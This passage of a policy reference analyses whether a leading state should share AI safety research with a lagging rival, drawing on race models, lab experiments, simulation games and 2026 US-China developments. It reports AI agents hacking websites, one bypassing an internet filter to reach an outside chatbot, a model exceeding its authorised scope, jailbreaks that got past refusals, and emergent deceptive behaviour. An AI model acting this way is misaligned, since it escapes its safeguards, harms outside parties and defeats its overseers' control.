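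Those extra six and a half months depend on a generous step in the calculation. In the game, the chance of disaster during a joint pause is set at 10%, and Gan applies the simulated 32% cut to that, which lowers it by 3.2 percentage points to 6.8%. But the simulated risk started at only 2.3%, so the simulated cut was just 0.7 points. Gan says that each percentage point removed adds about two months, so a cut of 0.7 points would extend the pause only to about month 20.

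The game's other risks are also lower than the simulation's. If a race carries the simulation's 80% risk, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so it can't deter cheating. In that case, the states can sustain a pause only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The direction of the effect seems more certain than any of these dates, because a safer pause is worth more to both states whatever the starting risk.

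### Who gains from the lower risk

Gan doesn't compare the two states' gains from matched research, but the payoffs make this easy to do. Each state values survival itself at Y and full control of the future at a further Z. If a state expects a share of that control, then a fall in the chance of disaster is worth

fall in risk × (Y + share of control × Z)

to it. With Gan's values of Y = 1 and Z = 4 and the game's cut of 0.032, this reference's arithmetic gives the following gains.

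| Leader's share of control | Leader's gain | Laggard's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 60% | 0.109 | 0.083 |

The leader gains more from shared safety research than the laggard does whenever it expects more than half of the control, because it would lose more in a disaster. If it expects 60%, its gain is 1.3 times the laggard's. Under Grieco's formula, the laggard would refuse to share research on those terms only if k, its sensitivity to the gap in gains, were above about 3.

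The pattern and the formulas are the same as in the open race when a losing system could still cause a disaster, with the share of control replacing the chance of winning. A state that loses all control keeps 1 out of a possible 5, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.8. If enmity were zero, the two states would gain equally from the cut. As enmity approaches 1, the gain of a leader with a 60% share approaches 1.5 times the laggard's.

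The result follows from how Gan sets up the payoffs, and the simulation adds no evidence for it. In the model, sharing safety research never changes either state's share of control, so the leader cannot lose by sharing.

Matched research also lowers the cost of inspection, which adds to both states' gains. When the states have equal shares, the least inspection that deters cheating at the start of a pause costs each of them 0.86 without matched research and 0.72 with it. This saving of 0.14 is larger than the 0.096 gain from lower risk. When the leader has a 60% share, each state saves about 0.13, which brings the leader's total gain to about 0.24 and the laggard's to 0.21. These totals assume that inspectors can check the safety programme at no extra cost. According to Gan, matched research still prolongs the pause as long as it raises the unit cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

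A laggard that expects only 40% of control has less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from cheating, so without matched research the states can sustain a pause only until month 2.9. Matched research would extend this to about month 9, by the same method as before. The leader therefore has a reason to help with the laggard's safety research even if it doesn't care about the laggard's gain.

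### If safety research also speeds up the laggard

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, safety knowledge has no effect on how fast either state advances. The laggard never holds back a system because it is unsafe, so a safety method can't lead it to release one sooner. These assumptions rule out the main way a leader could lose from sharing.

The assumption is doubtful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. For its own projections, it assumes that a company that puts 25% of its computing power into safety research gets as much capability progress from it as it would from putting another 5% into capability research. At that rate, safety research yields a fifth as much capability progress as capability research that uses the same computing power.

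*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan's companion paper about a single developer, uses the same one-fifth weight in some of its variants. Speed relative to full speed is then

√((x + 0.2s) / 0.51)

where x and s are the shares of computing power in capability and safety research. Applied to a pause, this formula gives an awkward result. A state that stopped all capability research but kept 5% of its computing power in safety research would still advance at 14% of full speed. If it moved the whole 50% from capability to safety research, it would advance at 46%. Such a pause would slow AI development a good deal without stopping it.

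This side effect has an advantage for the leader. In the model, the laggard's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date, and a leader that advances at least that fast is never overtaken. At 14% of its full speed, the leader would narrowly avoid being overtaken by a cheating laggard, as long as the laggard's own safety work gave it no similar boost.

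Suppose shared knowledge made both the laggard's own research and its copying 10% faster. In the simplified version, catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 10.9. The states could still sustain a pause until about month 23 with matched research, compared with month 18.9 without it. Matched research would shorten the pause only if the laggard became more than about 27% faster. With the smaller risk cut of 0.7 percentage points, that limit would be only about 5%.

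These are rough estimates, but they show what a leader would need to measure before sharing. The companion paper reaches a similar conclusion about a regulator that has to choose fixed shares of computing power without knowing how safety research works. In its main case, learning whether safety research also speeds up capability could help the regulator lower catastrophe risk by up to 5.9 percentage points, while learning whether safety research is weak would not help at all.

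The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish the results of all work done with their safety computing power, along with most of the code, so that any capability research hidden there would also be available to competitors. It would start by setting aside 5% of computing power for safety, a share low enough to be acceptable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, because companies that had to publish everything might keep their best methods out of safety experiments, making the results less useful.

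Between rival states, however, publishing safety research also gives the laggard any capability findings left in it. The AI Futures Project is more willing to accept this under an international agreement, where it favours publishing all AI research, than if the United States acts alone. It adds that the choice depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

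## Experiments on how people behave when they fall behind

People who fall behind may be more reckless than the frustrated laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, or they may give up. The most direct evidence comes from an online experiment in which pairs of people raced to develop a technology.

### An AI race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han asked each participant to run a company competing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who had taken more steps won 100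 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would lose them everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

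The data supported neither of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the rate was about 56% in both groups. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. Their results on race position come from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up patterns due to chance.

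The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest pattern is that players copied each other. For a player who had just chosen Safe and had an average lead, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 83% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002, where p is the chance of a pattern at least this strong if no real one existed).

The evidence on position is weaker. Players with a longer lead were less likely to choose Unsafe (coefficient −0.296 per step ahead, p = 0.048), but the effect is not statistically significant if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round (−0.238, p = 0.113).

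The two figures apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. The regression has another term of +0.466 for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, which more than cancels the −0.296. Adding up the coefficients gives the effect of a lead in each situation.

| Choices in the previous round | Coefficient per step of lead | Change in odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
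| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

Players who were ahead were therefore more cautious only if they had just chosen Safe, and mostly when their opponent had too. When both had just chosen Safe, a player one step behind had about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe than a player who was level. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind were less likely to choose it again, although the paper doesn't test the sums in the last three rows separately.

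Other versions of the analysis support the paper's title less strongly. Without the interaction terms, the coefficient for being ahead is +0.106, a weak effect in the opposite direction. In the type of regression planned in advance, position has a coefficient of −0.286 (p = 0.064), and the effect of the opponent's last choice falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057).

Part of the difficulty is that everyone started level, so position depended entirely on past choices. A player one step ahead had chosen Unsafe in two more rounds than its opponent. Players who like taking risks therefore tend to be ahead, which could hide a tendency to take risks when behind. But a player who is behind faces an opponent who has often chosen Unsafe, and may be responding to that rather than to its own position.

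Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model with four kinds of player. One always plays Safe, one always plays Unsafe, and the other two copy the opponent's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. The model roughly reproduces the differences between the risk groups, even though no player's strategy depends on who is ahead. If real laggards mostly copy, a leader's visible caution could restrain them more than a change in the size of the lead would.

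### Why a losing player had little to fear

The experiment somewhat supports the idea that a laggard is more likely to cut corners, but its rules made this an easy choice for a player who was far behind. A player certain to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and collect the extra 1.4 units. For a player certain to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, each Unsafe choice added almost seven percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 units.

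In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, the laggard gambles even though a disaster would hit both states. The experiment can't show whether people would do that, because one player's recklessness never harmed the other. This also removed the leader's main reason to share safety research. The players had no way to share safety knowledge, and they were individuals with a few pounds at stake rather than governments.

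The three risk levels allow a rough check on risk compensation, because lowering the maximum risk resembles giving both players the same safety method. The last column below shows the chance of a setback for a winner who chose Unsafe at its group's average rate.

| Maximum risk | Average rate of Unsafe choices | Winner's chance of a setback |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 51% |
| 60% | 56% | 33% |
| 10% | 64% | 6% |

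Players took more risks when the maximum was 10%, but the extra risk-taking cancelled less than one percentage point of a 28-point improvement over the 60% group. Behaviour barely differed between maximums of 90% and 60%. In the low-enmity example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a safety improvement made matters worse.

The comparison with the 10% group is confounded. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group months later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the regressions account for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in Unsafe choices between the groups is no longer statistically significant.

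### Laggards in patent races and tournaments

Economists have run similar experiments on patent races, in which players pay for research and the first to finish wins a prize. These experiments measure effort rather than danger, and their results differ on how players behave when they fall behind.

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a theory in which the leader invests more than the laggard. The race had several stages, and players could not be sure how quickly their research would advance. Leaders did not invest more than laggards, except perhaps when the laggard was far behind. Contrary to the theory, a wider gap also did not leave the leader as the only serious competitor.

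Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had players choose no effort, low effort or high effort in each period. Effort was highest when the two players were level, lower for leaders and lowest for laggards. Kassab and Xie set the starting positions, so some players began behind through no choice of their own. This makes the experiment better evidence about the effect of being behind than the AI race is.

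Luck may explain the disagreement. In Kassab and Xie's game, a given effort always produced the same progress, and under the theory behind it, a laggard two or more points behind should stop investing. Zizzo's laggards could hope for a lucky breakthrough. AI research is uncertain too, so a laggard a few months behind may have more in common with Zizzo's players.

Players who fall behind have less reason to give up if catching up costs them nothing. In a patent race, players save money when they stop investing, whereas in the AI race, Unsafe development was both faster and better paid. A real laggard may face both situations, and could spend less on expensive research while dropping safety checks that slow it down.

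Experiments on tournaments, where people compete for a prize by choosing how much risk to take, fit the AI race better. Fernández Domingos and Han cite six such studies published between 1987 and 2023. In their summary, people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win, when risk improves their standing against others, or when the winner takes most of the reward. Other studies they cite found that the response depends on the rules, gender and earlier results. A laggard that is unlikely to win might therefore take more risks, as the frustrated laggard does, but this tendency is far from universal.

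### Sharing between unequal players

Kassab and Xie's players also learned from each other. If both invested in the same period, each received one extra point of knowledge, and players invested more after rounds in which this happened. Shared knowledge seems to have encouraged them to press on, which would worry a leader who hoped that sharing would calm the race. But the knowledge moved players closer to the prize and had nothing to do with safety. Players may also have been responding to their opponent's continued effort rather than to the extra point, since they received the point only when both invested.

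An earlier experiment by Silipo (2005), which Kassab and Xie summarise, is closer to the decision a leader faces because players could choose to research together or separately. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started with one ahead, and partners tended to stop cooperating as they approached the finish. If states behave in the same way, joint safety research would be easiest to arrange early and between near equals.

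In *The IAEA Solution*, by contrast, a laggard close behind the leader refuses the bargain. That bargain requires the laggard to drop out of the race, whereas Silipo's players worked together and both stayed in. A close rival might accept joint research but still reject any deal that made its second place permanent.

### Simulation games in which the laggard can attack

Players in laboratory races cannot attack their rivals, as a desperate state could. The role-playing game Intelligence Rising allows attacks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators noticed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play governments and technology companies, usually American and Chinese. They negotiate, choose research projects and sometimes act in secret.

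In quite a few games, the lagging side attacked the leader to stop it from completing the most advanced AI. Sometimes this happened even after strong safety work, because the lagging side feared that the leader's system would impose the leader's values permanently. Sharing safety research may reassure a rival about accidents but not about domination. The facilitators came to see agreements that protect each side's autonomy as critical.

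No team, including those in the lead, ever delayed the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game, often to players who worked on AI or were training to. This fits poorly with the idea that a lead makes people careful, and it casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's hope that a leader would use part of its lead to work on alignment.

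The facilitators found that games often ended better when states shared research findings or coordinated their safety work. Some teams used others' results without contributing much, but the facilitators still thought shared safety research was worthwhile. The game's rules help explain why: several teams often finish in the same turn, each rolls dice to see whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. Every team therefore has a reason to want its rivals' systems to be safe, as in the version of the open race where a losing system can still cause a disaster.

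Gruetzemacher and colleagues also explain why some teams might reach the end of a race with much less safety knowledge than others. A team may keep its findings secret because they could reveal something about capabilities. Other teams may overlook published work, lack the skill to use it, or run out of time to adapt it to a different system. These last three problems would limit what a laggard gains even if the leader publishes everything.

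The games are better evidence of what could happen than of how often it would. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened when players tried something unexpected, and then wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from Europe and North America, including those who played China. The facilitators say these players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as serious about safety as the American one, but this is weak evidence about the real Chinese government.

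### Public views on cooperating with a rival

A government may also refuse to share because its public objects to the rival's larger gain. A survey experiment could measure this objection by describing the same safety deal to two randomly assigned groups and telling only one that the rival would gain more. The difference in support would roughly estimate the public's k, its sensitivity to the gap in gains. The surveys below cover related questions.

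In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important and viewed Chinese dominance very unfavourably. But they favoured multinational partnerships and partnerships between government and business for managing the most capable systems. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also reports strong support for staying ahead of China.

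Many voters would apparently give up some of the American lead in AI for safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most chose safety protections when they had to choose between the two. But the protections were domestic rules, and a voter could accept them and still object to giving China a safety method.

Support for international regulation is weakest in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to this question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

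People may not see competition and cooperation as alternatives. In an experiment reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), researchers showed Americans different messages about an AI arms race. Most groups agreed about equally with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China. Only one message changed views much. It reduced agreement with the military investment by 27%, and its readers were also more likely to think that the United States could not both invest and cooperate.

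## The United States and China in 2026

The United States would lose the most from sharing safety research if Chinese developers were close behind and were holding back finished systems they considered unsafe. Chinese developers are some months behind, but the developers that have announced delaying releases over safety concerns are American.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates of the US lead compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The gap between the two types roughly indicates the gap between the countries, because the strongest closed models are American and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

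Edwards and Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open-weight models were four months behind on average from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, they took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no model was clearly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as level if it scores higher in just 5% of repeated estimates. If it must have the higher score to count as level, the lag is six months.

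The same data allow a direct comparison of the countries. These are some of the strongest models that Epoch had scored by May.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
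| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |

Kimi K2.6 was almost eight points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which matches Epoch's average gap between open-weight and closed models. When Moonshot released it, the model also scored below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old. The American frontier rose 9.4 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so eight points is about seven months of progress at that rate.

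Both countries have released stronger models since May, and other measures give different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it in June, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which the lag was about seven months.

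The real gap is probably larger than the four-month figure. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its private tests may overstate the gap, since testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that can degrade their performance. American companies also keep some of their best models private, and Chinese companies may do the same.

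### The gap in cyber attacks

The laggard's general ability matters less to the leader than whether its systems could do serious harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured dangerous cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which compared two Chinese models with older closed ones.

On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore probably greater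 than AISI's headline range of four to seven months.

AISI had measured a wider gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. But it cautioned that the narrowing might not last, because two American models made unusually large advances in April 2026. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports that caution. Moonshot's Kimi K3 set a record for open-weight models in offensive cyber work but was still far behind leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

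The article's headline suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain the gap. Distillation is one way that diffusion happens. A laggard that relies on it may copy common skills well but fall behind on tasks that the stronger model refuses to perform.

These figures show the age of the American models that Chinese developers can match, not how long China would take to catch up. Catching up would take longer if China depended heavily on copying or ran short of chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in its effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export controls at the time, so his estimate is hardly neutral.

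Gan assumed a six-month lead in his simulation, which is within the range of these measurements, though the lead in the hardest cyber tasks may be longer. His twelve-month catch-up time is still a guess.

### How much each side invests in safety

Developers disclose little about the staff or computing power they devote to safety, and their promises are a poor guide to the actual amounts. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that research on controlling superintelligence would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team doing this research never received close to that amount.

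The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter controls on AI, grades companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades in the D range, but so did Meta and xAI. The index depends heavily on what companies publish, so it may undervalue safety work that Chinese developers don't publish. Even so, it suggests that a company's home country is a poor guide to how careful it is.

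OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that describes dangerous capabilities and how the company will respond when a model reaches them. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a similar framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Their framework has red lines that no model should cross and yellow lines that serve as early warnings, but because it comes from a research institute, it does not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek.

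Independent tests provide better evidence than documents. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI has an interest in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China. But AISI found something similar in 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but testers got past this by asking again. In the later joint test, Kimi K3 helped develop exploits without objecting.

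Part of this difference arises because Chinese developers release their models' weights, not because they spend less on safety. As AISI explains, a company can monitor and ban users and filter their requests only while it controls access to its model. Once people can download the model, they can also undo much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Chinese developers could therefore make little use of many American safeguards unless they stopped releasing weights.

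Chinese developers work hard to control what their models say about politics. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. This work does not protect against disasters, because a model can reliably avoid forbidden subjects and still help someone break into a bank. CAISI therefore scored political bias separately from security.

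The two kinds of work may share techniques, though. A method that made models obey instructions more reliably could help with both, and it might speed the release of a Chinese model awaiting political approval. Redwood Research's warning about safety measures adopted to satisfy outsiders would then apply, since the method would remove a delay unrelated to the danger.

More investment has not kept American systems under control. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A leader can put more work into safety than the laggard and still have the more dangerous systems, because its systems can do more.

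### Whose systems safety problems delay

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) stayed on hold until 28 August.

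A longer interruption followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

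OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is almost the same fault as in the example at the start of this reference, but here the model held back is the leader's.

Anthropic had similar trouble. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

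No comparable delay by a Chinese developer appears to be publicly known. This is only weak evidence that Chinese developers are careless, because a company can postpone a model without announcing it, and their models may not yet be capable enough to cause the same problems. If Chinese developers are about six months behind, they could encounter in 2027 the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Their response would be much better evidence of how careful they are.

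### Does the lead make American developers more careful?

In the Precipice race, a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is shorter. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now has a similar provision. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor and Transformer reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped the pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

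This supports the Precipice model's assumption, but Anthropic's closest competitors are American. In Epoch's May figures, Claude Opus 4.7 was 4.6 points ahead of the best Chinese model but about three points behind OpenAI's. If OpenAI or Google was already too close for Anthropic to pause, sharing American safety research with Chinese developers would hardly affect Anthropic's decision.

Competition among American companies also limits how much one company's pause sets the country back. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident at OpenAI, so the American frontier could keep advancing while OpenAI's newest model was delayed. The models leave out this effect because they treat each state as a single developer. If one company pauses for two months, it loses the full two months, but the national lead may shrink by much less.

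A fault common to all American developers could delay frontier AI development across the United States, and research that solved it would be worth more to the country than a fix for OpenAI alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to restrict risky training in August, which suggests that the problem of keeping agents within bounds isn't limited to one company.

### Methods that have already crossed

Chinese developers already use published American safety research. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek credits constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022. In Anthropic's version, a model rates answers against a list of written principles, and training favours the higher-rated ones. Anthropic developed the method largely to make models harmless without having people label many harmful answers.

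DeepSeek used constitutional AI to train V3 on tasks where no program could check the answers, with the model's own votes on answers as feedback. According to DeepSeek, this substantially improved results on subjective tasks. A safety method therefore helped a lagging developer build a better product, which is one of the risks that Bucknall and colleagues identified. DeepSeek's report doesn't show that the method brought V3's release forward, or that DeepSeek would have held V3 back without it.

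Help has also come from China, but mostly as open-weight models rather than safety methods. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that some models trained to write insecure code without telling the user became hostile and deceptive in unrelated conversations. They reproduced the effect in a Qwen model whose weights Alibaba had published. Outside researchers can inspect and retrain such a model in ways that most closed models do not allow, and AISI says some of its safety research requires access to model weights.

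Clear cases of American companies using Chinese safety methods in leading models are harder to find. Some may exist, since companies rarely list every source of their training methods.

These exchanges happened without an agreement between governments. To stop research from reaching its rival, a government would have to restrict publication, and it would lose some of the outside research that builds on its own. A formal agreement would add the most by covering what companies keep private, such as test results for unreleased models and details of failures inside their laboratories.

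### What the two governments have agreed

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since a meeting in May 2024. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, welcomed the decision in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* and argued that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition.

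The two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Xi visited Washington and the leaders agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their accounts of the result were similar. China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

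Neither account mentions shared safety research, and later statements come only slightly closer. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss global rules and standards (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). The most specific offer so far came on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

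Exchanging test practices is similar to developing shared protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues considered relatively easy to cooperate on. But a test improves safety only if the developer repairs the faults it finds or delays the release. A careful laggard might delay because of what a shared test found, which would lengthen the leader's head start.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In China's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

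The military agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the other could check compliance. A government that can't verify compliance with a simple rule about weapons would find it much harder to verify that its rival had shared its safety findings honestly.

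The governments then scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue begins") in Taiwan's United Daily News. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had led the September round, and officials were again preparing the meeting as part of the trade talks. This arrangement gives economic officials a large role in a technical subject, and it could let a tariff dispute stall AI cooperation.

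The incident channel may help even if the two countries exchange no research. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, raises the possibility of an AI agent from one country entering sensitive infrastructure in the other. It is unclear how either government could assure the other that it hadn't ordered an attack. A working channel could make that easier, provided the governments agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

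Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the same newspaper that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks. This fits Lieshout's argument that a state far ahead worries less about unequal gains. Chan still thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### How well the models fit

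The delays of 2026 look most like the second of the three release-date cases, in which the leader waits for safety and the laggard doesn't. The leader in that case was overtaken, but American developers are far enough ahead to keep their lead despite a short delay. With a six-month capability lead and a two-month safety delay, the United States would keep a head start of four months. If joint research halved the delay, the head start would be five months. Giving Chinese developers a finished fix would not shorten the head start as long as they weren't waiting for one.

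If Chinese developers would also have to wait two months for a fix, sharing it with them could shorten the American lead by up to two months. That would be a real loss, though smaller than the uncertainty in current estimates of the lead. It would become serious if the lead fell to two or three months or if Chinese developers would otherwise face much longer delays.

For now, the United States may have no finished fix to share. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not solved the problem, so any sharing would have to be joint research, which would also save American developers time. The United States would risk exposing more than China, because anyone can already download and test many of China's best models.

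The evidence on cyber attacks supports the version of the open race in which a losing system can still do harm. Although GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier, it could carry out parts of an attack on a company network. OpenAI's agents reached outside websites before release, so even a model that is never released can harm people in another country. The United States therefore has a reason to care about safety at Chinese laboratories, whoever finishes first.

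But the harm seen so far is far smaller than the disaster in that model, in which both states lose everything. The network AISI used also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that an AI model could defeat a well-protected target.

Much of the danger from Chinese models may also come from deliberate misuse. Bessent said that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If the attackers work for the Chinese government, better safety methods won't stop them, because the developer doesn't want to prevent the attack. If they are criminals, safeguards that still work after a model's weights are released could help both countries. Washington has more to gain from sharing methods to prevent accidents and criminal misuse than from hoping that shared research will restrain Chinese intelligence agencies.

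Enmity remains the hardest condition to judge. The two governments have agreed to talk about incidents, but in the week of the Shenzhen summit the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Trump also says that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Washington seems to care a great deal about finishing first, though it is unclear how much danger it would accept to do so. If so, it would probably agree to exchange test methods well before it let Chinese researchers examine a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

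## Past transfers of safety technology between rivals

Long before AI, the United States had to decide whether to help nuclear rivals make their weapons and reactors safer. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why a state shares nuclear safety and security technology with a rival in some cases and withholds it in others. He compares American cooperation with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to American cooperation with China, including attempts that failed.

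*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an argument that transfers of safety technology between rivals depend on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. A government can pass on a simple idea by describing it. Transferring a complex technology takes much more trust, because specialists from both countries have to work together and each side may expose secrets in the process.

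Ding explains when states share safety technology, but not which side gains more. Three cases partly answer that question. In each, the leader is the side with the more advanced nuclear technology.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

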